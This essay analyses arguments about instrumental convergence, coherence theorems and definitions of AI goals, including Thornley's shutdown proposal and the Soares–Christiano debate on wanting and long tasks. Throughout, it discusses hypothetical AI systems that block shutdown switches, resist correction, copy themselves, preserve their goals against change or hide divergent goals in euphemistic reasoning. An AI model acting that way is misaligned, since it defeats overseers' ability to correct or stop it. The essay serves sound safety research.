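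Suppose a robot has a random number generator wired to its motors, and over three moments it twitches, keeps still and twitches again. It has maximized a utility function that gives 1 to that history and 0 to the other seven possible histories. If it instead breaks down after the second moment, it has maximized a function that ranks breaking down then above everything else. This robot won't gather spare parts to protect its future twitching, but a superintelligent agent that wanted as much twitching as possible might well do so. Both are expected-utility maximizers, so we can't tell from that description which of them we have.

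Shah points out that in a world without chance, the conditions require little more than transitivity, which means that preferences don't run in circles. An AI that could predict everything perfectly would presumably be no less dangerous than one that couldn't, but nobody could conclude that it would take over just because its preferences are transitive.

He makes a related point about the warning that even a slightly wrong utility function can cause a catastrophe. If a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, a slight error could be giving 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe, which is not a catastrophe. The warning makes sense for functions that get some broad concept wrong, but these are a small and unusual part of all utility functions over histories.

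Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces the argument to two premises, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. Fernandez thinks the argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also grants that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

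Counting possible goals doesn't restore the prediction of power-seeking. In his series of posts *The Causes of Power-seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner finds that his results depend on what the utility function ranks, and that there is no tendency towards power if it ranks whole histories of actions and observations. For example, suppose a robot can either let someone lock it in a bare room or stay free, and afterwards it twice raises either its left or its right arm. In the room it always sees a blank wall, while outside each movement opens a different door. Either choice leaves four possible histories, because a history includes the robot's movements as well as what it sees. If the utilities of the histories are independent draws from the same distribution, without ties, the best history is equally likely to follow either choice.

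| What the utility function ranks | Histories in the room | Histories outside | Chance that staying free is best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions and observations | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Observations only | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |

Freedom gives this robot an advantage only if it cares about what is behind the doors. If it cares just as much about how it moves its arms, it has as many ways to be satisfied inside the room as outside it.

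A defender can reply that training would remove such goals. Reinforcement learning usually rewards what happens later, so a system that traded fruit in circles because it liked circular histories would score badly. Shah agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot, and he thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems. But this reply depends on facts about builders and training methods. It supports the coverage claim that advanced systems will care about outcomes, which needs its own evidence because the theorem about coherent preferences doesn't provide any.

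Grace (2021) defends a more modest role for coherence in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She uses "goal-directed behaviour" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Her argument concerns the preferences a system actually has, not those an observer could invent for it afterwards. A system that pursues its favoured outcomes inconsistently gets less of what it favours than it could, so the system and its designers both have a reason to remove the inconsistency. Her example of an apparent money pump is a trip to Paris. The traveller ends up back home with less money, but has lost nothing by their own standards if they wanted the trip.

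Grace allows that this force probably doesn't act on a system with no goals, and that how strongly it acts on other systems is unclear. It may become strong as soon as a system has weak goals, or only when the system is already close to fully goal-directed. Shah still has doubts about the earlier step, from being intelligent to having even weak goals.

A ranking of whole histories is not a reasonable definition of "goal", because it gives even a rock a goal. It still matters because, without further premises, a coherence argument shows only that an agent has such a ranking. A narrower definition, on which an agent cares about both outcomes and how they come about, is harder to dismiss. A builder who wants to finish a house without stealing any timber clearly has a goal, and may finish nearly as fast as one who steals.

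### Incomplete preferences

Completeness is the easiest of the four conditions to doubt. A student might be unable to decide between a place to study law and a place to study medicine. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 with the law place would settle the matter, but it may not. She then prefers law with £100 to law without it, but has no preference between medicine and either of them. No utility function fits this pattern, because it would have to give medicine the same number as both law options while giving those two options different numbers.

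According to the coherence argument, a trader can exploit a student who has no preference between a place to study law and a place to study medicine, whether or not the law place comes with £100. If she holds the law place with £100 and the trader offers her the medicine place in exchange, she may accept, since she doesn't prefer either one to the other. The trader then offers her the law place without the money, and she may accept again for the same reason. She then has the law place without the £100, which she likes less than what she started with.

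Tarsney assumes expected-utility maximization in his own results but is sceptical of arguments that optimization must produce it, and he refers readers to criticism by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales. Thornley argues that coherence arguments need a theorem showing that an agent must either be representable as an expected-utility maximizer or risk following dominated strategies, and that no such theorem exists. The student, for example, can protect herself by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She may still swap law with £100 for medicine, but after that she will refuse law without the money. Sami Petersen has formalized a choice rule of this kind and argues that it keeps agents with incomplete preferences away from dominated strategies without in effect completing their preferences. Bales argues that even if an agent avoids exploitation,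 it does not follow that it acts as though it maximized expected utility.

A defender can answer that a clever agent would complete its preferences voluntarily, because it would gain by doing so. We can picture an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of two members, each with a utility function, that accepts a change only if neither member objects. Suppose half of the possible changes are worth +10 to the first member and −1 to the second, and the other half are the reverse. If each member vetoes whatever hurts it, the committee accepts nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept every change, each gains 4.5 per change on average. A committee that follows this agreement maximizes the sum of the two utility functions, so it behaves like an ordinary expected-utility maximizer.

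This reply works only where the members can bind themselves to such bargains and each expects to gain. Thornley has proposed a kind of incompleteness designed for the choice of whether to let people shut the agent down. His agents would prefer one course of events to another only if both lasted equally long before shutdown.

Suppose an agent runs a shop, and its owner may shut it down after one day. For a small cost, it can block the switch. With invented figures, its choice looks like this:

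| | Chance of shutdown after day one | Profit if it runs for one day | Profit if it runs for two days | Expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the switch alone | 0.50 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Block the switch | 0.01 | 4 | 8 | 7.96 |

An agent that maximizes expected profit blocks the switch. An agent of Thornley's kind compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. Blocking gives it a profit of 4 instead of 5 if it runs for one day, and 8 instead of 9 if it runs for two. Blocking is worse at each length, so the agent leaves the switch alone. The committee argument doesn't change this result. If we give the committee one member for each length, neither member gains when the other length becomes less likely, so they have nothing to trade.

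Thornley contrasts this with two more familiar aims, which are to give an agent goals that completely match human preferences and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Both depend on complicated facts about what people want. For example, avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resisting, but avoiding it by satisfying the user does not. A preference that depends only on length is simpler, so Thornley expects it to be easier to instil by training.

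The proposal blocks the derivation for survival but leaves most of the others intact. At each length, the shop agent still does better with more money and influence, so it may try to acquire them at other people's expense. It also has no preference about resisting shutdown if resisting would not leave it worse off at any length. It would need a further reason not to leave a copy of itself running elsewhere.

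Incomplete preferences clearly count as goals. The student has goals, and a definition that denied this would no longer describe what we mean by "goal". A capable system could also have such preferences without falling far behind its rivals, since it can plan as well as they can for any given length of operation. The disadvantages would appear in unexpected situations. For instance, an owner might want the shop agent to buy a backup battery, but an agent that doesn't care how long it runs has no reason of its own to buy one.

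### Goals with a deadline

An agent with a complete ranking of outcomes may still have no use for power if its goal has a deadline too short for power to help. Gathering resources would only delay Gallow's milk-delivery agent, for example. A comment in a 2025 discussion thread, *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue driven agents*, describes a superintelligent child who wants to eat as much candy as possible in the next ten minutes and doesn't care what happens afterwards. Taking over the world's candy factories would produce far more candy, but not within those ten minutes.

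The arithmetic shows how far this protects anyone. Suppose an agent with *T* minutes left achieves *r* units of its goal per minute, and that it could spend *d* minutes gathering resources that would raise the rate to *R*. Starting at once gives it *rT*, while gathering first gives it *R*(*T* − *d*). Gathering is therefore worthwhile only if

*d* < *T*(1 − *r*/*R*).

If the child has ten minutes, eats one sweet a minute, and needs eight minutes to fetch a machine that would let it eat four a minute, it gets ten sweets without the machine and eight with it. If it has twenty minutes, it gets twenty without the machine and forty-eight with it. A cleverer child who can fetch the machine in six minutes would get sixteen sweets with it in ten minutes, so the machine is worth fetching even with the shorter deadline. A deadline that keeps today's system harmless might not keep a system harmless if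 it can acquire resources much faster.

Limiting how much an agent wants restrains its resource gathering less than limiting how long it cares. Bostrom's example of an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources indefinitely to make sure it had made 32, but an agent that stops caring at noon has no use for resources it would get after noon.

Goals can also have a limited subject matter. Omohundro illustrated his drives with chess, but chess programs became far better than any human without trying to close other programs on the same computer to get more memory. They search only through chess moves, and closing another program isn't one. Yet a program that learns how widely to search could do this indirectly. If a very wide search filled the memory, the operating system might close other programs to free some. The search would then have more memory, the program would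 play better, and training would reinforce the wide search. The program would have learned to take memory from other programs without representing them. So a system with a narrow goal can still learn habits that affect the wider world, even though it makes no plans about it.

Errands are bounded and are among the clearest examples of goals, so definitions that allow bounded goals are certainly reasonable. Pessimists reply that people will also want AI for very difficult tasks, including protection against other AI systems. One participant in the thread about virtue-driven agents argues that an agent seeks only as much power as helps it achieve its goal, so instrumental convergence has strong implications only when the task is very difficult. A short-sighted agent can also lose out in trade. It will always give up everything after the year 2200 in return for whatever it wants now, and an agent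 with a longer view can offer that trade to everyone.

An agent with bounded goals can therefore compete where work divides into short tasks that people can assign and check one at a time. How much valuable work divides this way is an empirical question about the economy, which we can't answer by defining "goal".

### Rules, virtues and aversions

Some agents care about what they do, not only about the outcome. Matt MacDermott's post *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue driven AIs* (2025) asks whether instrumental convergence holds for AI systems whose basic motivation is a virtue, such as being a loyal friend. MacDermott thinks some version of it is surely true of pure consequentialists, which choose all their actions for the sake of some outcome.

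A simple case of honesty shows the difference. Imagine a system that reads a temperature and announces it. We could give it the virtue of announcing whatever the thermometer shows, or the goal of minimizing the gap between the announcement and the thermometer. An agent with the second motive might heat the room to match an announcement it had already made. As a participant in the thread explains more generally, it is quite difficult to specify a virtue like this one as an outcome to bring about.

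Another participant objects that power is useful for virtue too. An AI that wanted to be an equal partner with other beings could gain a lot of power and enforce equality on everyone. This is a good objection if the agent tries to *maximize* virtue, in itself or in the world. It is weaker if the agent does what an equal partner would do in its present situation, since equal partners don't conquer each other. MacDermott finds both kinds of agent conceivable, and acknowledges that he would need an argument for which one training is likely to produce.

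It is also unclear how to build the second kind. A consequentialist agent has a general method for turning intelligence into action, which is to predict the outcome of each action and choose the action with the best outcome. One critic in the thread doubts that virtues offer a comparable method. Programmers could write out what a loyal friend does in each situation, and the program would not show instrumental convergence because the programmers could add any exception they liked. But each new situation would add to their work. Another participant answers that virtue in Aristotle's sense includes practical wisdom, which involves understanding the consequences of actions.

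MacDermott's own picture combines the two. An inner process often chooses actions for their outcomes, but it serves an outer process that tries to embody certain virtues. A critic in the thread replies that this leaves most of the difficulty unexplained, because anyone who knew how to keep a consequentialist process serving virtues could probably use the same technique to keep it serving people. The critic accepts that if that problem were solved, the inner process would have no reason to take over the world to complete easy, bounded tasks. But this assumes *soft optimisation*, which does not pursue every small improvement in the chance of success. Without it, the critic adds, an agent has an incentive to gain power whenever more power makes success slightly more likely. The critic also expects some of the tasks to be difficult and unbounded. MacDermott is less sure, because serving a virtue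 might limit which actions the inner process considers.

An agent might also be averse to power in itself. Tarsney admits that such preferences would prevent any instrumental goal from being absolutely convergent, since a strong enough aversion could outweigh any advantage. But he thinks they may not affect the weaker claims about what random agents are more likely to do, because if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it.

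This reply assumes that agents' likes and dislikes of power for its own sake balance out, so that its usefulness leads most of them to seek it. Suppose power would help an agent's other goals by 1 unit, and the agent's liking for power in itself is equally likely to be anywhere from −3 to +3. The agent seeks power if the total is above zero, which is true of the two thirds of agents whose liking is above −1. Now suppose training lowers every agent's liking by 2, so that it lies between −5 and +1. Only a third of agents still seek power, although it is just as useful to them as before.

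Tarsney says that his reply depends on ignorance, and leaves a full treatment to other work. Developers of real systems don't choose preferences blindly, since they can reward a system for asking permission and penalise it for taking what it wasn't given. Whether the resulting aversion is strong enough, and extends to situations unlike those in training, depends on the training and can't be inferred from symmetry.

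The effect of an aversion also depends on how it is worded. A system averse to its own seizing power has a reason to hold back, but one that aims to minimise seizures of power by anyone might seize power to prevent others from doing so. Prohibiting one route to power also leaves others open, so a capable planner with strong goals of its own may find a route that its trainers didn't think to penalise.

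Pessimists also expect goals to prevail in a system where one part pursues outcomes and the rest follows rules. The goal-directed part might gradually remove whatever gets in its way. Shah finds this plausible but notes that proving it would require assumptions about the rest of the system. For instance, the rest might include a rule against the AI modifying itself, which the goal-directed part would have to overcome.

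A definition that allows an agent to pursue goals within moral limits is clearly reasonable, because most people's goals are like that. Such limits don't have to make a system much less capable. Someone who wants to get very rich loses little by being unwilling to commit murder, since the best ways to get rich rarely require it. The limits are a greater disadvantage when rivals gain a great deal by doing what they forbid. A system that only followed rules and pursued nothing might not have goals in any ordinary sense, and the argument for AI risk would need some other description that fits such a system.

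### Keeping a goal over time

Bostrom expects agents to protect their final goals, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that instrumental rationality requires this. The paper distinguishes *means-rationality*, adopting suitable means to an end, from *ends-rationality*, choosing ends on the basis of reasons. An ends-rational agent could drop a goal after finding good reasons against it. But instrumental convergence is usually paired with the *orthogonality thesis*, that nearly any final goal can go with any level of intelligence. Southan, Ward and Semler therefore assume a superintelligence that is only means-rational.

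Suppose such an agent wants to make paperclips but abandons that goal at noon. Until noon it takes every means that making paperclips requires, and afterward it no longer has the goal, so it never neglects a required means to a goal it has.

Philosophers disagree about what means-rationality requires, and the argument has to work on both main readings. On the *narrow-scope* reading, if you have a goal, you are required to take the necessary means. On the *wide-scope* reading, you are required not to have a goal while failing to take the necessary means. For example, someone intends to catch the nine o'clock train but is still in bed at half past eight. On the wide-scope reading, she can meet the requirement by getting up or by giving up on the train. On the narrow-scope reading, she must get up as long as she intends to catch the train, but the requirement lapses once she drops that intention.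 She therefore violates neither requirement if she changes her plan.

A person might still make a mistake by abandoning a goal, if keeping it would have made their life go better. Southan, Ward and Semler exclude this case by assuming an AI without well-being, which can't make that kind of mistake. They also exclude systems that keep a goal only because their programmers made it impossible to change, which has nothing to do with instrumental convergence.

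The best reply is that an agent usually changes its goals by acting, and it still has its old goals when it acts. Suppose the paperclip maker can press a button that will make it indifferent to paperclips a minute later. Pressing the button will lead to fewer paperclips, and the agent still cares about paperclips when it decides whether to press it. Not pressing the button therefore serves a goal it has now, so an expected-utility maximizer will refuse to press it, without needing any special requirement to preserve its goals. The timing problem is more serious for an agent that can simply stop wanting something, as people do, because there is no earlier act that its old goal gives it a reason to avoid.

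Even an agent that judges by its present goal may want to change that goal. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to push the button on its left as often as possible. Pushing the left button makes pushing the right button its only goal, and pushing the right button changes its goal back. The agent can't push the left button without losing its present goal, so the best way to achieve that goal includes changing it.

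Tarsney assumes that his agents are certain their utilities will never change, so his results about power neither support nor undermine the claim that agents will protect their goals.

A reasonable definition of "goal" can allow goals to lapse, since people abandon goals they really had. But a system that often dropped its goals halfway would be of little use for long projects, so developers have a commercial reason to select for stable goals. That kind of stability can come from training and doesn't require the system to resist correction. Even if the timing problem holds, it has limited consequences for AI risk. Systems whose goals last only a month may still seek resources and freedom from interference during that month, and goals that drift can become dangerous.

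### Promoting a goal

All of these disputes use the idea that something can help with, or "promote", a goal. Nathaniel Sharadin, whom Tarsney cites as a sceptic about instrumental convergence arguments in general, argues that this idea itself needs an account. He considers two kinds of account from the philosophical literature, one based on probability and the other on how well the world fits the goal, and argues that neither supports the alarming conclusion.

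On a probabilistic account, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some baseline. Say the milk-delivery agent has a 95 per cent chance of success if it walks to the shop, 96 per cent if it first commandeers a fleet of vans, and zero if it stands still. Commandeering the vans raises its chance by 96 percentage points relative to standing still, but by only one point relative to walking. Someone who shows that power promotes most goals relative to doing nothing has therefore shown very little about what an agent will choose when it has a decent ordinary option. On a fit-based account, an act promotes a goal if it brings the world closer to what the goal describes. A warehouse full of steel wire is not yet any closer to being full of paperclips, so it is unclear whether acquiring the wire promotes the goal before the agent starts bending it.

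Expected-utility theory doesn't need a separate notion of promotion. It compares each option with all the others, so the baseline is the other options, and it values the wire by the paperclips the agent expects to make from it. Sharadin's challenge therefore applies more strongly to informal versions of the argument, including Bostrom's, than to the theorems. But a defender who uses expected-utility theory to answer the challenge returns to one particular definition of "goal", and has to argue that advanced systems will fit it.

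## Optimization as steering that can be observed

Some definitions of "goal" and "optimizer" depend only on what a system can be seen to bring about, because its preferences can't be seen from outside. These definitions can apply to a system that ranks outcomes, one that follows rules, or one with no plan at all. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on such a definition when they say that an AI wants, in the behaviourist sense, whatever it reliably steers towards.

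The coverage claim is easier to test under these definitions than under those from decision theory, because an experimenter can put an obstacle in a system's way and watch what happens. Deriving power-seeking from these definitions is harder, because the behaviour that makes a system an optimizer may have nothing to do with power.

### Optimization power in bits

In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how strongly a process optimizes. The measure ranks all possible outcomes from best to worst and uses *p*, the share of them that are at least as good as the actual outcome. The *optimization power* of the process, in bits, is log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*). If 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the actual one, the process has 10 bits of optimization power, because 1,024 is 2<sup>10</sup>. Each additional bit halves *p*.

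Suppose a house could be at any temperature from 20°F to 100°F, and a thermostat keeps it between 70°F and 74°F. If all temperatures in that band are equally good and all others are worse, the thermostat has kept the temperature within 4 of the 80 possible degrees, or one part in 20, which is about 4.3 bits of optimization.

This figure depends on which outcomes we count as possible. If the weather is always 72°F, the thermostat never turns anything on. It still scores 4.3 bits if we count every temperature a house could have, but zero if we count only the temperatures the house would have had without it. The score also depends on how we rank outcomes. A stone in a ditch gets as many bits as we like if we rank outcomes by how close the stone is to the exact spot where it lies, so we have to choose the ranking before we look at the outcome.

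Even with a sensible ranking, a high score is not a sign of danger. A calculator that correctly multiplies two 50-digit numbers picks one answer out of about 10<sup>100</sup>, which is 332 bits, yet Ngo thinks a calculator probably has none of his six traits of goal-directed agency. Yudkowsky described intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains, rather than equating it with a high score. That description excludes the calculator, but we can't infer from it whether a system that fits it will seek power. Some results, such as a cure for ageing, may be so hard to achieve that any system would need a great deal of money and equipment, but we infer that from our knowledge of medicine, and knowing the number of bits doesn't strengthen the inference.

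### Targets, basins and disturbances

The AI safety researcher Alex Flint proposed a definition in 2020 that does not require a ranking. He defined an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move into a small set of states, the *target set*, from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*. It keeps moving towards the target set even when something disturbs it along the way.

For the thermostat, the target set contains every state in which the house is between 70°F and 74°F, and the basin contains every temperature from which the heater or air conditioner can bring the house back to that range. If someone opens a window in winter, the house cools down and the heater warms it again, but if someone cuts the power, the house stays cold. The thermostat therefore optimizes with respect to open windows but not power cuts, and a claim that something is an optimizer in Flint's sense is incomplete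 unless we also say which disturbances it can overcome.

Flint applies the definition to a whole physical system without dividing it into an agent and an environment. In one of his examples, the construction of a house, the system includes the builder, the tools and the timber. If some of the timber disappears, the builder fetches more and still finishes the house. A tree also qualifies, since it grows towards a mature form from many starting conditions and can recover from losing a branch. But the builder's target is easier to change than the tree's. New drawings are enough to make the builder put up a barn, while turning an oak into a pine would take different genes. Flint calls this property *retargetability* and treats it as one of the ways in which optimizing systems vary. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem relies on a similar property of decision rules.

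### Goals that predict behaviour

Another approach is to ask whether supposing that a system has a goal helps an observer predict its behaviour. In what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*, we treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires just means behaving in ways that this strategy predicts reliably and in detail.

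The strategy works well on a chess computer, because looking for a good move is much easier than tracing the currents in the circuits. We can also apply it to a lectern, by supposing that the lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that it is already in the right place, but we learn nothing that we couldn't have predicted from the lectern's weight.

Matt MacDermott and three colleagues turned a similar idea into a number in 2024. They start from a supposed utility function and predict the system's choices from it, assuming Boltzmann choice, so that options with higher expected utility are more likely. They adjust how strongly the system favours better options until the predictions fit its behaviour as well as possible. Then they compare these predictions with a guess that gives every option the same probability. The bigger the improvement, the more goal-directed the system is towards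 that utility function. For a choice among *n* options, the score in bits is

log<sub>2</sub> *n* + the average of log<sub>2</sub> *P*(*a*),

where *P*(*a*) is the probability that the best-fitting prediction gave to the option the system actually took.

A mouse reaches a junction where one path leads to cheese and the other doesn't. If the mouse always finds the cheese, the hypothesis that it wants cheese predicts every choice with certainty, and the score is 1 bit, the highest possible with two options. If it finds the cheese nine times in ten, the score is about 0.53 bits, and if it finds the cheese half the time, the score is zero. The score is also zero for any outcome the system can't affect, because all its options are then equally good and the supposed goal predicts nothing.

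A researcher can try many utility functions and keep the one that predicts best, but has to limit the candidates, because a function that rewards exactly what the system did would predict its behaviour perfectly, just as someone could invent one to fit Shah's twitching robot. Two functions that predict the same choices in the tested situations also get the same score, even if they imply very different behaviour elsewhere.

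### Shutdown as one more disturbance

The thermostat fits all of these definitions. It hits a small target, brings the house back to it after disturbances, and behaves as we would predict if it wanted the house at 72°F. But it doesn't seek power or even try to stop anyone from unplugging it, so the derivation claim is false for the definitions as they stand.

A defender can respond by making the definition stricter. Flint's version is convenient for this, because we can require the system to overcome a longer list of disturbances:

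| Disturbances the system overcomes | Example | What follows about shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cold weather, open windows | A thermostat | Nothing |
| Late deliveries, price rises, faulty software | An AI that manages building projects | Nothing, though the same skills could help it avoid shutdown |
| All of these, and people's attempts to stop it | An AI that finishes the building whatever its owner does | It resists shutdown, almost by definition |

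The longest list includes resistance to shutdown, so nobody needs a theorem about random utility functions to show that a system fitting the definition resists shutdown. But the claim that advanced AI will fit the definition then includes the claim that it will resist shutdown, so all the evidence has to come from how people build and train these systems.

A system can also resist shutdown without seeking power. A computer worm can survive people's attempts to stop it if it copies itself to new machines faster than anyone can clean the old ones. It meets the strictest definition in the table for the target of staying in existence, yet it may have no use for money or influence and no way to plan for them. To establish the catastrophic pursuit claim, we would also need to know that the system overcomes disturbances by planning and that control over people would help it reach its target.

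In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, gave a reason to expect systems of the strictest kind. MIRI's *The Problem* defines goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. It holds that solving long-term problems is essentially the same thing, because it takes both skill at getting around obstacles and a disposition to keep going. If an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle just as a wall is. So are being shut down and being given a new goal, much as Bostrom argued. MIRI holds that an AI needs only to be highly capable and goal-oriented to treat all of these as obstacles.

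But unlike a wall, a person can change the task. Flint's definition helps here because it doesn't fix where the system ends. If we count only the AI and the building site as the system, a call from the owner cancelling the project is an outside disturbance. If we also include the owner, the call is part of how the system steers, as it would be if the owner had phoned a human contractor. Both descriptions fit the way the AI deals with late deliveries, so watching it do that won't tell us which is right.

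The intentional stance has the same limitation. Suppose an AI has managed twenty building projects, and none was cancelled. We could explain its behavior by saying that it wants to finish each building, or that it wants to do so unless the owner cancels. Both explanations make the same predictions until an owner cancels, and only the simpler one implies that the AI will object. When Dennett applies the stance to people, he starts by attributing basic desires, such as those for survival and food. Starting with a desire for survival in an AI's case would assume part of what the derivation claim is supposed to prove.

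### Wanting and long tasks

Early chatbots showed little sign of wanting anything, and some people asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. Soares replied in a 2023 post that the systems of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. He claimed that their apparent lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks were more or less the same fact.

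Soares argues that the world is large and surprising, so no long plan survives intact. If each setback redirected a system towards a new target, it would rarely hit its original one. A system that succeeds must be good at getting round obstacles and turning back towards its target, and for Soares this ability is what wanting means in the behaviourist sense. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside.

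Soares accepts that wanting comes in degrees. But he holds that an AI that succeeds at long tasks without wanting to a greater degree than before would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising.

He then claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that a system may pursue a different target from the one its developers trained it on. An alien watching early humans might have concluded that they wanted to pass on as many genes as possible. When humans later invented birth control, it became clear that they had wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, which had happened to go together with having descendants. If an AI is excellent at removing obstacles and its targets also differ from the ones it was trained on, it would treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle to remove.

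Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, disagreed in the comments, arguing that a system may be very good at answering the question "Which action would produce the most X?" without wanting X. We could test this by asking it about Y instead. If it still works towards X, it wants X in a way that matters for AI risk. If it gives equally good advice about Y, it may only have a general skill at working out which actions lead to which outcomes.

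Christiano pointed out that language models already pass the behaviourist test in one sense. If a user asks how to achieve something and then meets an obstacle, the model suggests a way round it, and a program that carries out the suggestions will often succeed. But the user can change what this system "wants" by typing a different request, whereas arguments for AI risk depend on people being unable to control what an AI wants or to discover it by testing. Christiano accused Soares of defining wanting so that anything that completes a long task wants to complete it, and then drawing conclusions that require wants people can neither control nor discover by testing.

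He was objecting that the argument used one definition to decide which systems it covers and another to derive the risk. A language model that plans for whatever task it is given meets the first, looser definition, but only a system with a target of its own has reason to resist its users.

Christiano expected a system that earns high reward in a wide variety of situations to be particularly likely to want reward, or something that had reliably gone along with reward in training. He thought this was closer to a tautology than Soares's claim and had little to do with the length of tasks. Since AI systems were getting steadily better at longer tasks, he also wanted Soares to make a concrete prediction by naming a task they wouldn't manage until they wanted things. He worried that the answer would be something like going to the moon, and that Soares would still be writing similar posts when AI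 had made research ten times faster.

### Advice at every step

One commenter answered Christiano by quoting Soares's earlier argument that good advice can't be separated from wanting in difficult cases. If an AI were asked for a complete plan for a programme of biological experiments, the plan would have to cover what to do after every possible result, and some results would require a new theory before anyone could choose the next experiment. Writing such a plan in advance would take far too much memory and time. A chess program has the same problem, which is why it checks the board again after each move.

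According to Soares, an advice-giving AI faced with such a request can only fail, propose a plan that involves running a reasoning system as events unfold, or ask for each new observation and return one action at a time. The first option is useless. In the other two, a system is steering events by reasoning about them as they happen, and calling it an adviser doesn't make it safe.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, saw no reason why people couldn't keep asking for the best next action as things change. He imagined an AI working on a six-month project in one-hour stretches. After each hour, a person rates how much the work seems likely to help the project, and the AI is trained only on these ratings. Greenblatt thought such an AI was much more likely to end up wanting to take actions the rater would approve of than wanting the project's final result.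 The project would still reach its goal, much as a company can carry out a ten-year plan through employees who focus on the current week.

Greenblatt's example weakens the claim that the two facts are the same, because the long-term goal can belong to whoever writes the rating instructions. It doesn't show that developers will train AI this way. He accepted that doing so might reduce performance, though he doubted that the reduction must be immense, and he noted that training on results that take months to arrive would itself be very expensive. An AI that wants high ratings isn't necessarily safe, since it might impress the rater in ways that don't help the project. But if what it wants doesn't extend past the hour, it has less use for power that takes longer to acquire.

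### Whether the model or the whole system wants

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, defended Soares in a different way. He said that language models do want things when suitably trained and prompted, especially when they run in a loop with a program that carries out their plans. He placed a chatbot low on a scale of wanting and the same model inside such a program higher, and he expected future systems to be higher still. In his view, a system still wants things even if people can read and control what it wants. He thought Christiano had made a lack of human control part of the definition of wanting, when it should be a separate question.

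Greenblatt and Kokotajlo largely agreed about the facts. In the agents of 2023, people designed the loop and wrote the prompt, and they could read the model's written reasoning before it acted. Greenblatt emphasised that the long-term steering came from the program, which people understood, while the model, which they didn't, contributed one step at a time. The system as a whole could pursue a distant goal, but nothing in the model gave it a reason to resist its users. He thought this was at least a plausible way for an AI to carry out long tasks without dangerous wanting, and that it contradicted what Soares had written.

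Kokotajlo thought it showed only that some wants are transparent. He proposed first establishing that success at long tasks goes with wanting, and then asking whether people will still be able to see and control what future systems want. He expected this to become harder, because with enough reinforcement learning, a model's written reasoning might stop reflecting how it decides. For instance, the model might learn to use euphemisms when it considers whether its goals differ from its developers'.

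Kokotajlo's reading makes Soares's claim easier to accept but much less useful to the argument for AI risk. If a program counts as wanting whatever goal a user types in, almost any useful agent wants things, and the argument needs a further premise about loss of control. Christiano made a similar point at the end of the exchange. He said that if Soares meant this, he couldn't see why anyone should read the post. People could instead look at agents that already achieve goals and be told that it will be scarier when more competent ones want something different from us. Kokotajlo replied that he was already giving people almost exactly that pitch.

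Alex Turner wanted predictions that could separate Soares's theory from its rivals, and he offered one himself. He was 70 per cent confident that by 1 December 2025 AI would be able to write novels that readers, in a blind comparison, preferred at least half the time to a novel picked at random from a typical American bookshop. He was 85 per cent confident that, if this happened, an AI as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. A commenter called aysja objected that the whole disagreement was about what "tool-like" means, and that nobody yet understood the difference between tools and agents well enough to measure it. Turner answered that they could ask a number of AI researchers how much a system seemed to want things. Such a survey would settle a bet, but if the researchers disagree about what "want" means, their answers would reflect that disagreement.

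In a later review of the post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepted the connection but denied that it dooms humanity. An AI might want both to complete its project and to act with integrity, and the desire for integrity might be strong enough to win when the two conflict. The way its desires work might not make turning on people look attractive in new situations. People might also stay involved in every long project and never build fully autonomous systems. Byrnes considered each possibility difficult to achieve, but objected that Soares had discussed none of them.

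### Diagnostic dilution

*MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* (2025) makes a more general objection to MIRI's essay. It gives the example of someone who is about to meet a stranger and wonders how many children the stranger has. The number is a non-negative integer that fits into 32 bits, and almost all such integers are greater than a million, so the person concludes that the stranger probably has more than a million children. The post calls the mistake here, forgetting that the number is a number of children, *diagnostic dilution*. We want the probability of *A* given *X*, but we work out the probability of *A* given *Y* instead, where *Y* is a vaguer fact implied by *X*.

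The same pattern can produce a true conclusion by luck. Suppose Bob is a doctor. He can prescribe medicines, so he can probably prescribe Ozempic. If Bob were a vet instead, he could also prescribe medicines, but the conclusion would be false.

According to the critic, MIRI reasons about AI as follows. If we imagine an AI building football stadiums on its own, we can see that it must deal with unreliable suppliers, negotiate with planners and decide what to spend money on, so it will behave in many goal-directed ways. Systems that pursue goals often try to eliminate agents that threaten them, so the stadium builder probably will too. But when we imagine the work in the same detail, nothing in it requires the AI to eliminate anyone. We reach that conclusion only when we switch from thinking about stadiums to thinking about goal-directed systems in general.

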